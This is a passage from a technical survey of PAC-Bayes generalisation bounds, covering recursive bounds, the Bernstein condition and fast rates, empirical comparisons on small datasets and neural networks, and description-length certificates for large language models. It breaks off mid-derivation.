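With two stages, the recursion uses the same data split as the informed-prior methods and has a lower test error, but its bound is much looser than the excess-loss bound because it includes half of the first posterior's bound, which has a KL term. On MNIST, the first posterior's bound is 0.370, so half of it contributes 0.185. The second stage adds 0.136, for a total of 0.321. The excess-loss method instead uses the noise-free reference network, whose risk it can bound without a KL term.

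That reference network is also the best predictor in the experiment. Its error on the half of the MNIST images it was not trained on was 0.026, which gives a certificate of 0.029, far below every bound in the table. On Fashion-MNIST its error was 0.112. The paper reports a certificate of 0.145 for it, but the kl inequality for a single predictor gives about 0.118. A user who wants a reliable classifier, and does not specifically need a randomised one trained through a PAC-Bayes bound, is better served by the reference network and its held-out certificate.

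### What the recursion contributes

Over the eight stages on MNIST, the KL between successive distributions fell from about 1,850 at the second stage to about 18 at the last. The certificate fell from 0.612 to 0.158. Further stages would have helped little, because the last stage bound was 0.074, and if later stage bounds had stayed at that value, the certificate would have levelled off at 0.148.

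The recursion reduces the KL, but it does not remove the training error from under the root. The excess loss takes the values −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1, and is at least 1 − γ exactly when the current posterior errs. One part of each split-kl bound is therefore an ordinary kl limit on the posterior's error rate, multiplied by 1 − γ. The previous certificate contains the same kind of limit for the previous posterior, and so on back to the first stage. The weights of these limits add up to one:

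(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)γ + … + (1 − γ)γ^(T−2) + γ^(T−1) = 1.

The final certificate is a weighted average of ordinary kl limits, plus terms for the disagreements between successive posteriors. It is tight only if the KL is small at the later stages, which receive most of the weight.

But if the KL is small at the last stage, the plain informed-prior bound is tight too. The seventh distribution, π₇, does not depend on the last 30,000 examples, so it is a valid informed prior for the final posterior. From the published training errors and KL values, with the paper's confidence levels and its correction for estimating the training error by sampling, we calculate that this bound is about 0.120 on MNIST and 0.203 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.158 and 0.242 from the recursion. The same calculation reproduces the paper's bounds for the plain informed prior, 0.408 and 0.440, to within 0.001.

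In these experiments, the recursion helped mainly with training. The staged procedure produced better priors and posteriors than the other PAC-Bayes methods, but a simpler bound would have certified the result more tightly. A user can compute both certificates at δ/2 each and report the smaller. The recursive certificate is more useful when the last chunk is small, because the simpler bound then uses few examples. This could happen when data arrive over time, a setting that *Recursive PAC-Bayes* leaves to future work.

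### Recursive bounds for reinforcement learning

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the recursion for any bounded loss and any suitable PAC-Bayes bound at each stage, and applies it to simulated walking robots. After training a control policy, the experimenters ran it for 100 episodes and trained noisy networks to predict its future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The certificate covers the squared error of these predictions and does not directly limit how often a robot falls.

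Across five simulated robots, deeper recursion generally gave tighter bounds, and six stages usually gave the tightest. The improvement was clearest for robots that have to keep their balance. In the humanoid environment, six stages gave bounds about as tight as non-recursive ones computed from twice as much data. This matters because collecting episodes on a physical robot is expensive. The non-recursive comparison split the data evenly between learning the prior and computing the bound, and the paper does not report the plain informed-prior bound for the recursion's final posterior. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from the staged training and how much from the recursive certificate.

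The guarantee also requires independent data, whereas successive states in an episode are strongly correlated. The experimenters thinned the data to reduce this correlation, but thinning alone does not make states from the same episode independent.

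## When the reduced term shrinks faster than one over root n

With a fixed KL and a positive training error, the gap in the kl bound shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The gap can shrink faster in a bound that uses V_n in place of the training error, if V_n falls as the sample grows. The Bernstein condition, a standard assumption in learning theory, describes when this happens and how fast. The faster rate applies only to the part of the bound that contains the KL.

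### Risk and excess risk

Let h_best be the predictor with the lowest risk among those the learner can choose. The excess risk of a predictor h is

Δ(h) = L(h) − L(h_best),

and Δ(ρ) is its average over ρ. A bound on the risk limits how often a predictor errs. A bound on the excess risk limits how much better the learner could have done with the same set of predictors.

Bounds on these two targets can shrink at different rates. If the learner has only one predictor to choose from, its excess risk is zero, but sampling noise still leaves its risk uncertain. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) uses this case to show that no high-probability bound on the gap L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) can shrink faster than 1/√n in general, because the central limit theorem implies fluctuations of that size even for a single predictor.

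Write Δ_n(ρ) for L_n(ρ) − L_n(h_best), the excess risk as measured on the sample. The gap then splits into two parts:

L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) = [L(h_best) − L_n(h_best)] + [Δ(ρ) − Δ_n(ρ)].

The first bracket is the noise of one fixed predictor and does not depend on the KL. Only the second bracket can shrink at a fast rate. Because the first bracket averages to zero over samples, a bound on the average gap can shrink at a fast rate overall, but it does not certify the result on the sample at hand.

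### The Bernstein condition

The Bernstein condition holds with exponent β, between 0 and 1, if there is a constant B such that every predictor h satisfies

E[(ℓ(h, Z) − ℓ(h_best, Z))²] ≤ B · Δ(h)^β.

For the 0-1 loss, the left-hand side is the probability that exactly one of the two predictors errs. If β is positive, a predictor whose risk is close to the lowest must make nearly the same mistakes as h_best. A larger β makes this requirement stronger.

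The condition holds with β = 1 when labels are flipped at random. Suppose the learner can choose the true rule and noise flips each label with probability p < 1/2. If h disagrees with the true rule on a fraction d of inputs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so the left-hand side of the condition is d. On those inputs h is wrong with probability 1 − p and the true rule with probability p, so Δ(h) = (1 − 2p)d. So β = 1 and B = 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25 for p = 0.10. The synthetic data of Mhammedi and colleagues, in which noise flips a tenth of the positive labels, also satisfy the condition with β = 1.

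For losses between 0 and 1, the condition always holds with β = 0 and B = 1, but it is then uninformative. In the earlier example, where many predictors all have a risk of 0.10 and err independently, it fails for every positive β. Any of the predictors can serve as h_best, and the others then have zero excess risk. On 18% of examples, exactly one of any two predictors errs, so the condition would require 0.18 ≤ B · 0^β, and the right side is 0 when β is positive.

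Intermediate exponents arise when labels become noisier near the decision boundary. Let the input x be uniform between −1 and 1, let the label be 1 with probability (1 + x)/2, and let the learner choose a threshold above which it predicts 1. The best threshold is 0. A threshold t > 0 gives a different prediction from the best one on a fraction t/2 of inputs and has excess risk t²/4. This fraction is the square root of the excess risk, so β = 1/2 and B = 1.

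Two better-known conditions for classification imply the Bernstein condition if the learner can choose the best possible classifier. Massart's condition requires the probability of label 1 to be at least τ away from 1/2 for every input, which gives β = 1 with B = 1/(2τ). Tsybakov's condition allows probabilities close to 1/2 but limits how common they are. If the share of inputs whose probability of label 1 is within s of 1/2 is at most a constant times s^α, then β = α/(1 + α). The threshold example has α = 1.

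The squared loss gives β = 1 with no assumption about the noise if the set of predictors is convex, meaning the learner can also choose any weighted average of two predictors. Moving from h_best towards h then cannot lower the risk, so the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most Δ(h). If predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1, the losses of h and h_best differ by at most twice the difference in their predictions, so B = 4. Grünwald and colleagues give the same constant without mentioning convexity, but convexity is necessary. For example, if the labels are fair coin flips and the learner can choose only "always 0" or "always 1", the two predictors have equal risk but different losses on every example.

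A large B can make the condition useless in practice. Suppose h_best has a risk of 0.100 and all the other predictors have a risk of 0.101, with independent mistakes. Then the condition holds with β = 1 only if B is at least about 181. With a KL of 300, the fast rate then gives a smaller bound than the slow one only beyond about 110 million examples, by the calculation below.

### From variance to rate

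Suppose the learner finds a posterior whose training error is no higher than that of h_best, so that Δ_n(ρ) ≤ 0. Let V be the mean squared excess loss relative to h_best, averaged over ρ, and let c = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n. Apart from a smaller term, Bernstein's inequality for the excess loss gives

Δ(ρ) ≤ sqrt(2Vc).

Under the Bernstein condition, V is at most B · Δ(ρ)^β. (Averaging over ρ preserves the inequality because x^β is concave.) Substituting this and squaring both sides gives Δ(ρ)² ≤ 2Bc · Δ(ρ)^β, and therefore

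Δ(ρ) ≤ (2Bc)^(1/(2 − β)).

The excess risk now appears on both sides of the inequality. As the posterior approaches h_best, the two disagree on fewer examples, so the comparison is less noisy and the bound on the excess risk falls further. The table shows the result for B = 1, KL = 300 and δ = 0.05.

| β | rate for a fixed KL | n = 60,000 | n = 6,000,000 | data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
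| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 4 times as much |
| 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.047 | 0.0022 | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | n^(−1) | 0.010 | 0.0001 | twice as much |

If h_best makes no mistakes, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1, because the squared 0-1 loss equals the loss itself. This case includes the fast rate that the ordinary kl bound gives at zero training error. The Bernstein condition extends the fast rate for the excess risk to problems where even the best predictor makes mistakes.

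### What Theorem 7 predicts

The calculation above uses h_best, which the user doesn't know. The bound of Mhammedi and colleagues instead uses V_n, which compares the posterior with references h₁ and h₂ trained on the two halves of the data. Their Theorem 7 shows that the part of the bound containing V_n still benefits from the Bernstein condition. Let ε = 2·ln(K/δ), where K is the number of candidates for η. If the condition holds with exponent β, there is a constant C, independent of n, such that with probability at least 1 − δ,

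min over η of [c_η·V_n + (COMP + ε)/(ηn)] ≤ C · [Δ(ρ) + Δ(h₁) + Δ(h₂) + ((COMP + ε)/n)^(1/(2 − β)) + (COMP + ε)/n].

The left-hand side is the first bracket of their bound. The three excess risks appear on the right because V_n measures disagreement between the posterior and the references. If the posterior and the references are all close to h_best, they are also close to one another. The fourth term has the rate from the previous calculation, with COMP as the complexity. The last term is no larger than the fourth when COMP + ε is below n.

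The proof first inserts h_best between the posterior and each reference. For any numbers a, b and d, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − d)² + 2(d − b)². So V_n is at most a constant times the squared excess losses of the posterior and the references, now measured relative to h_best. The Bernstein condition limits the expected values of these squares. To get rid of the power β, the proof uses an inequality of the form

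ηB · Δ^β ≤ βΔ + (1 − β)(ηB)^(1/(1 − β)),

which holds for β < 1 and separates the excess risk from η. The observed squares can exceed their expected values, and the posterior depends on the sample, so the proof then applies the change-of-measure inequality again. This adds another term of order COMP/(ηn). It remains to choose η. Balancing η^(1/(1 − β)) against COMP/(ηn) gives η of order (COMP/n)^((1 − β)/(2 − β)), and both terms are then of order (COMP/n)^(1/(2 − β)). For β = 0, η has to shrink like sqrt(COMP/n), which leads to the slow rate. For β = 1, a constant η is enough.

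A user doesn't need to know β, B or any excess risk, because the certificate uses only the left-hand side, which is computable. The theorem explains why that side should be small. It doesn't guarantee a fast rate for every learning algorithm, since the three excess risks also have to shrink quickly. For the references, Mhammedi and colleagues suggest the predictor with the lowest training error. For models with a fixed number of parameters, its excess risk is of order n^(−1/(2 − β)), up to logarithms. With a continuous prior, the posterior can't put all its mass on that predictor, but a Gibbs posterior achieves the same rate if the prior is well chosen. (This is the exponentially weighted posterior that minimises the λ-bound for a fixed λ.)

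The theorem's constants are too large for numerical predictions. For a loss between 0 and 1, the proof multiplies Δ(ρ) by about 7.5 and each reference's excess risk by about 3.7. If all three excess risks are 0.004, these terms add up to 0.06, which is more than the gap of 0.033 in the kl bound. A direct calculation for labels flipped with probability 0.10 gives a much smaller number. With an excess risk of 0.004, each predictor disagrees with the true rule on 0.5% of inputs, so the posterior and a reference disagree on at most 1%. This is the V_n of 0.01 from the running example, which adds only 0.0039 to the bound.

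### The part that stays slow

Theorem 7 leaves out the last bracket of the bound, which bounds the risk of the references. This bracket contains no KL term, and it shrinks only like 1/√n if the references' error rate stays above zero, which is unavoidable when even h_best has a positive error rate.

The next table extends the running example to larger samples. COMP stays at 600 and the references' error at 0.10, while V_n starts at 0.01 and falls in proportion to 1/n, as we would expect for β = 1. The two middle columns are calculated from the theorem as printed, and the last column gives the gap in the ordinary kl bound with KL = 300 and a training error of 0.10.

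| n | part with V_n and the KL | part without a KL | PAC-Bayes-kl gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.0242 | 0.0042 | 0.033 |
| 600,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 | 0.0099 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0031 |

At six million examples, the part without a KL divergence is already the larger of the two. Mhammedi and colleagues also found in their experiments that this part dominated once the sample was large enough. Once it dominates, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n, as the kl bound does, but its gap is about a fifth of the kl bound's.

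The advantage grows if the KL increases with the sample size. For example, if the KL grows like √n, the square-root term of the kl bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With β = 1 and suitably small excess risks, the KL part of the other bound shrinks like 1/√n, no slower than the part without the KL. Separating the noise of the references from the KL can therefore improve the rate of the whole bound, even though neither bound converges faster than 1/√n.

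### Fast bounds that nobody can compute

PAC-Bayes bounds on the excess risk reached fast rates long before bounds on the gap did. They are usually oracle bounds, which compare the learner with what someone who knew the data distribution could achieve. A typical one assumes the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and a loss between 0 and 1. For a Gibbs posterior ρ̂ with λ = 1/max(2B, 1), it states that

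E_S[Δ(ρ̂)] ≤ 2 · min over ρ of [Δ(ρ) + max(2B, 1) · KL(ρ‖π)/n].

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the excess loss relative to h_best. The Bernstein condition bounds the variance term by a multiple of Δ(h), and the chosen λ makes that multiple at most 1/2. At least half of the excess risk then remains on the left-hand side, and solving for the excess risk gives the factor of 2.

With M predictors and a uniform prior, setting ρ to h_best gives an average excess risk of at most 4B·ln M/n when B ≥ 1/2. For B = 1.25, ln M = 300 and n = 60,000, this bound is 0.025. Without the Bernstein condition, the bound is sqrt(ln M/(2n)) = 0.050. With six million examples, these bounds fall to 0.00025 and 0.005.

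This bound is useful for predicting how fast an algorithm learns, for example when comparing two priors before collecting data. A user can't turn it into a certificate, because the minimum involves the true risks of all the predictors and the correct λ depends on B. Even a known value of 0.025 would limit only the distance from the best available risk, which could itself be 0.01 or 0.40.

Some fast bounds lie between the two types. For the squared loss over a convex set, β and B are known, so the excess risk of the predictor with the lowest training error has a computable bound if the predictor's complexity does. Adding this bound to an upper bound on the risk of any reference, computed from separate data, bounds the predictor's risk, since no reference has a lower risk than h_best. For the 0-1 loss, B depends on the label noise, which the user rarely knows.

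### Priors that see the data in disguise

Grünwald and colleagues improve on Theorem 7 by replacing the three excess risks with a single one measured on the training sample. They also allow a different kind of data-dependent prior. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, called a ghost sample, and pair each training example with one ghost example. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, but not on which member of each pair belongs to the training sample. Let KL' be the KL from such a prior, averaged over ghost samples. With high probability, up to terms of order ln ln n in the complexity,

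L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) ≤ min(1, 2β) · Δ_n(ρ) + 8 · (KL'/(n·η_max))^(1/(2 − β)) + a term of order 1/√n without a KL.

Here η_max is the smaller of 1/4 and about 1/(7.2B). The first term is zero or negative for a learner that minimises the training error, because its training error can't exceed that of h_best. In the proof, the squared excess losses come only from the ghost sample, which the learner has not trained on, so the Bernstein condition limits their mean directly.

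The main example is a learner that chooses a threshold among the whole numbers, with labels flipped at random. No prior fixed in advance can give substantial weight to every threshold, so the ordinary KL can be arbitrarily large. But once the 2n examples are known, the learner can output only about 2n thresholds. A uniform prior over these gives KL' ≤ ln(2n), so the complexity term is of order (ln n)/n. The same approach gives bounds for deterministic predictors with continuous parameters.

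The constants are again too large for the bound to be useful numerically. For β = 1, B = 1.25, KL' = 300, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.36 and the last term is 2.6, which is more than the maximum possible risk of 1. The version for the average over samples has no 1/√n term and a smaller constant, but still gives 0.18. Grünwald and colleagues acknowledge that the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues has the advantage that the user can compute all of it.

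### Models with more parameters than they need

The KL can make even a fast bound large for a model with many parameters. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, show that the parameter count can greatly overstate the relevant complexity. Their assumption is a stronger form of the Bernstein condition with β = 1. It limits the exponential moments of the excess loss, not just its mean square, and so also covers some unbounded losses. Let s be the constant that links the variance to the excess risk. For a Gibbs posterior with a small enough parameter ω in place of λ, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

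Δ(ρ) ≤ 2/((1 − ωs/2)ωn) · [−ln E_π[e^(−(1 + ωs/2)ωn·Δ(h)/2)] + ln(2/δ)].

The average over the prior is large if the prior gives enough weight to predictors with low excess risk. If the prior weight of predictors with excess risk below r behaves like r^κ for small r, the average shrinks like n^(−κ), and the bound is of order κ·ln n/n. The exponent κ is the real log canonical threshold, a quantity from algebraic geometry.

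In a regular model with d parameters, κ is d/2. It can be much smaller if many parameter settings give the same predictions. For example, if a model has two parameters with a smooth prior and its excess risk is (θ₁θ₂)², the excess risk is zero along both axes and κ is 1/2 instead of 1. For neural networks with ReLU activations, Wang and Yang show that κ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function, however large the trained network is.

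They also calculate κ exactly for matrix completion, in which the learner reconstructs a matrix from some of its entries. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, 20 columns and a true rank of 2, and a model that allows rank 10, κ is only 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the model's 10,200 parameters.

These results describe rates, and the constants can hide the improvement at realistic sample sizes. In the matrix example, the bracket also contains a constant of order 100 · 1,020 times a logarithm, with an unspecified factor. At n = 60,000, κ·ln n is only about 12,000, so the constant may well dominate. The bracket is also multiplied by at least 4s/n, where s is 36 for regression with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1. A true function that needs 1,000 parameters would then give a bound of about 13 at n = 60,000, even without the additive constant, whereas the excess risk cannot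 exceed 4. The bound is also an oracle bound, because κ depends on the unknown true function.

### Fast rates in online learning

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and the learner updates its distribution over predictors after each one. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator ρ chosen in hindsight. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, studies learners that multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−η·loss) after every round. At a fixed η, the regret after T rounds equals

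η·V_T + (KL(ρ‖π) − KL(ρ‖q_T))/η,

where π is the initial distribution and q_T the final one. The "intrinsic time" V_T adds up how much the predictors' losses varied within each round, weighted by the learner's current distribution. The formula is an identity and holds for any sequence of losses, with no assumption about where they come from.

With a well-chosen η, regret usually grows like sqrt(V_T), but it can stay bounded if the sequence satisfies a condition similar to the Bernstein condition with β = 1. In a simple version, V_T is at most B times the regret. By the identity, the regret is then at most ηB times itself plus KL(ρ‖π)/η. Setting η = 1/(2B) gives a regret of at most 4B·KL(ρ‖π), however many rounds there are, so the average regret shrinks like 1/T. Balsubramani extends such fast rates to learners that adjust η to the intrinsic time as they go.

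Regret, like excess risk, is a relative measure, so a learner with constant regret against a predictor that errs 10% of the time will eventually err about 10% of the time too. A user can certify an online learner's average risk on independent examples by applying Biggs and Guedj's kl inequality for online references to the learner's observed losses. This certificate requires no KL or regret bound, but its gap again shrinks like 1/√n if the error rate stays positive.

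## What the bounds achieve in tests, from small datasets to language models

On a dataset of fixed size, constants and logarithmic terms can outweigh a better rate, so users have to compute the bounds to see which is smallest. The main tests since 2019 combined a reference predictor, a new inequality and informed priors, and the informed priors accounted for most of the improvement. For large language models, the main penalty in the bound comes from the number of bits needed to describe the model, and using the variance of the loss helps most when there are many training tokens per parameter.

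### Eight small datasets

Mhammedi and colleagues tested their bound on eight binary classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for comparing learning algorithms, using the logistic regression and Gaussian posteriors described earlier. For each bound, they chose the posterior's noise from a list of about log₂ n values and divided δ among those values. The uninformed prior was a Gaussian centred at zero with variance 1/2, the value that worked best on average for the competing bounds.

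In the main comparison, the un-expected Bernstein bound had both a reference and informed priors, while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound had neither. The un-expected Bernstein bound was smaller on six of the eight datasets. An appendix repeats the test with informed priors for every method:

| dataset | training examples | test error | kl, prior at zero | kl, informed priors | un-expected Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
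| Haberman | 244 | 0.272 | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.521 |
| Breast cancer | 560 | 0.068 | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.185 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 0.046 | 0.216 | 0.152 | 0.191 |
| Banknote | 1,098 | 0.058 | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Chess endgames | 2,556 | 0.044 | 0.165 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.173 | 0.312 | 0.284 | 0.293 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.002 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.195 |

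With informed priors, the kl bound was the tightest on seven of the eight datasets and slightly looser than the best bound on Adult, the largest. Informed priors lowered the kl bound by 0.019 to 0.064 on the six larger datasets but raised it on the two smallest, where half the data is too little to learn a good prior.

On Adult, informed priors alone reduce the kl bound from 0.234 to 0.198, and adding the reference and the new inequality reduces it only slightly further, to 0.195. A reference also helps without informed priors. Biggs and Guedj used online references with their own inequality and obtained 0.211 on a slightly larger training set. The two gains overlap because both depend on stable training. If half of the data produces nearly the same classifier as all of it, the informed prior is close to the posterior, and the reference makes nearly the same mistakes.

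The smallest differences in the table are not reliable. As noted earlier, the printed logarithm for two informed priors is too small by ln(4/δ). If the experiments used that formula, the correct kl values would be about 0.002 higher on Adult and about 0.01 higher on Banknote, where the kl bound would no longer be the tighter one. The un-expected Bernstein theorem also has a gap, in the bracket that covers the references' errors. The two methods nearly tie when both have informed priors.

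Tolstikhin and Seldin's variance bound and Catoni's bound did worse in the appendix's experiments. On Adult they gave 0.200 and 0.203, and Haberman was the only dataset on which either was tighter than the un-expected Bernstein bound. But these two bounds were at a disadvantage, because each used half of the data for the prior and the other half for both the posterior and the bound, whereas the other methods used the whole sample.

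One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Mhammedi and colleagues complained, as did the meta-reviewer, that it had not tested its components separately. Another reviewer wrote that practitioners would do better with a simpler form of the kl bound, since it was about as tight. The results in the appendix support this second point. They also partly address the first complaint by isolating the effect of the informed priors, but the appendix does not test the reference without informed priors, or the new inequality without a reference. Two reviewers also asked for a comparison with the stability bounds of Rivasplata and colleagues, which the published paper mentions but does not test.

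### The 2022 replication

*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* repeated the logistic-regression test with 20 runs per dataset and informed priors throughout. It compared the kl bound, which used no reference, with the un-expected Bernstein and split-kl bounds, which did. All three performed about equally well.

The paper attributes this to the informed priors, which leave little for a reference to improve. It adds that the two methods combine naturally, since the data set aside to train a reference can also be used to train an informed prior.

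Sample size is probably part of the explanation too. In the running example, the training error is 0.10, the KL from each of two informed priors is 30, and V_n = 0.01. With 60,000 examples, a reference still lowers the certificate from 0.116 to 0.111. With 2,500 examples, the certificate is 0.190 without a reference and 0.187 with one. In the smaller sample, the reference takes about 0.03 off the part of the bound that contains the KL, but bounding the reference's own risk adds 0.027. V_n would probably also be larger than 0.01 with so few examples, which could make the certificate higher with a reference than without one.

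### Weighted majority votes

The same paper tested the inequalities on majority votes, where losses with three values arise in a different way. Let W be the share of the posterior's weight that errs on a random example. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least 1/2. Applying Markov's inequality to W² gives

risk of the vote ≤ 4·E[W²].

E[W²] is the average tandem loss, the probability that two predictors drawn independently from ρ both err. Subtracting a constant α below 1/2 before squaring gives a more flexible bound:

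risk of the vote ≤ E[(W − α)²] / (1/2 − α)².

For example, suppose that predictors drawn from ρ err on 10% of examples, and that two independent draws both err on 2%. The earlier bound of 2L(ρ) gives 0.20 for the vote, the tandem loss gives 0.08, and the version with α = 0.075 gives 0.059. (These figures ignore the uncertainty from estimating the quantities on a sample.)

For a pair of predictors, the loss with the offset α is (1 − α)² if both err, −α(1 − α) if exactly one errs, and α² if both are right. With α = 0.075, these values are 0.856, −0.069 and 0.006. When the predictors are accurate, the middle value in size, 0.006, is the most common, so inequalities that exploit low variance should give tight bounds. Yet Wu and colleagues' Bennett-based bound was looser than an older bound that applied the kl inequality to the ordinary tandem loss.

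*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* replaced the Bennett-based step with either un-expected Bernstein or split-kl. The ensembles combined five kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, and each test had 10 runs. Both replacements consistently tightened the bound, so the offset was not what had made it loose. But the tightened bounds were only about as good as those from the kl inequality on two-valued tandem losses. A second experiment, which reweighted the trees of random forests, gave similar results.

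### Neural networks

For neural networks, the training error under the root was a visible problem from the start. Mhammedi and colleagues' example of deep networks with a training error near 0.03, mentioned earlier, comes from Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiments. A randomised network has zero training error only if it makes no mistakes anywhere in a sizeable region around the trained weights. The KL divergence in those experiments also grew substantially with the sample size, so the square-root term shrank more slowly than 1/√n.

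A smaller factor under the root would help such a network only if the KL were moderate. In the bound q + sqrt(2qc) + c, where c is the complexity per example, the square-root term at q = 0.03 is larger than the last term only when c is below 0.06. With 60,000 examples, that means a KL below about 3,600. Above that, the last term is larger, and the user needs a better prior or a simpler description of the network.

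Later work mostly reduced the complexity. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, trace one approach to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 measured a network's complexity by the length of its compressed code. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues shortened the code by training networks in a low-dimensional subspace and rounding the weights. In 2024, the eight-stage method in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* reached a certificate of 0.158 on MNIST for randomised networks.

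Bazinet and colleagues obtained much lower certificates by first training an ordinary network on part of the data. They used 20% of the training set for MNIST and 60% or 70% for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and continued training with a PAC-Bayes bound. The results, at δ = 0.01, were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| test error of the randomised network | 0.8% | 11.3% |
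| KL | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| PAC-Bayes certificate | 2.3% | 14.0% |

The small KL means that the posterior is still close to the pretrained network, so the certificate is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. With about 34,000 MNIST images left for computing the bound and a KL of 4.7, the exact kl bound allows a gap of only about 0.3 percentage points, but the reported certificate is 1.5 points above the test error. The difference could come from a looser form of the bound or from the correction for estimating the error with sampled networks. A reference predictor could remove at most a fraction of the 0.3 points.

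### Certificates for ordinary networks

A certificate for a noisy network does not cover the ordinary, noise-free network that people would deploy. Bazinet and colleagues transfer the guarantee from a surrogate network h, which has a good certificate, to a target network f. They use the inequality

L(f) ≤ L(h) + the probability that f and h give different answers.

They bound the last term with examples that neither network has trained on. These examples need no labels, since the term depends only on the two networks' answers.

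This is similar to splitting a risk with a reference predictor, but every disagreement now counts as an error by f. With labels, an example that f gets right and h gets wrong would lower the estimate of L(f), and one that both get wrong would leave it unchanged. Without labels, the bound has to assume that f is always the one that errs. The resulting certificates for the target network depend strongly on how the surrogate gets its own certificate:

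| source of the certificate | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| surrogate trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| surrogate with a short compressed code | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| randomised surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| bound for the target alone, from a partition of the input space | 86.6% | 90.6% |

The target networks had test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%. The best surrogate's own certificate is an ordinary held-out test, so it needs no complexity term. The PAC-Bayes surrogate does worse because its noise makes it disagree with the target more often.

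The method makes sense when labels are expensive, but in these experiments the roughly 10,000 examples per dataset used to measure disagreement had labels. Testing the target directly on them would have certified an error of at most about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR10.

### Language models and the length of their description

A trained language model is normally a single set of weights, without a posterior distribution over weights. Bounds for language models therefore use the older weighted bound for countable classes, in which ln(1/π(h)) replaces the KL term. The prior π gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If the compressed model is C bits long, ln(1/π(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C.

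Papers often call these bounds PAC-Bayes bounds, and they correspond to the special case of a posterior on a single predictor. But "description-length bounds" is more accurate, since they don't average over a posterior. They also involve much longer descriptions, with a language model taking billions of bits, whereas the running example's KL of 300 corresponds to just over 400 bits.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first generalisation bounds for large language models that improved on random guessing. It treated each document as one independent example. Since a training set contains far fewer documents than a model has parameters, the model had to be extremely compressed. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical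 text.

Their own bound counts tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. Tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues use Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sequences in which each term may depend on earlier ones. For m tokens and a loss with range Δ, the bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ·sqrt((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

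The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, so the model's predictions are mixed with a small amount of random guessing, which keeps every probability away from zero and therefore limits the loss.

"Expected loss" has a narrower meaning here than before. It is the loss expected if the next token were drawn again for each context in the data, so the bound does not cover contexts from new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative, because many different tokens could plausibly follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of it closely tracked performance on other tasks.

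They applied the bound to Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong. The last column gives the approximate size of the square-root term for the top-1 error, assuming exactly 2 bits per weight.

| model | certificate, bits per token | certificate, top-1 error | square-root term |
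|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20 points |
| random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | |

Subtracting the last column from the certificates leaves training errors of roughly 41%, 39% and 38%. The largest model predicts best but has the worst certificate, because its description is ten times longer than the smallest model's. Replacing Hoeffding's variance of 1/4 with the actual variance would change the bound on top-1 error little, since a 0-1 loss with mean 0.4 has variance 0.24.

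These certificates reflect more than simple word statistics. On another dataset, the smallest GPT-2 model had a certificate of 7.6 bits per token. The best certificate for a Markov chain, which predicts each token from counts of what followed the preceding few tokens in the training data, was 10.5 bits.

### Using the variance of token losses

The negative log-probability has a range much larger than its typical variation, so a variance-sensitive bound can help more with this loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives such a bound for sequences of tokens. It is also a description-length bound, with no posterior.

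Let X_k be the model's loss on token k, and let Y_k be a forecast of that loss from the preceding tokens alone. Finzi and colleagues use the loss that the model itself expects, computed from its own probabilities for the next token. Suppose that X_k exceeds Y_k by less than Δ, and let A_k = (Y_k − X_k)/Δ. For D tokens and a number s between 0 and 1 from a fixed list K, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

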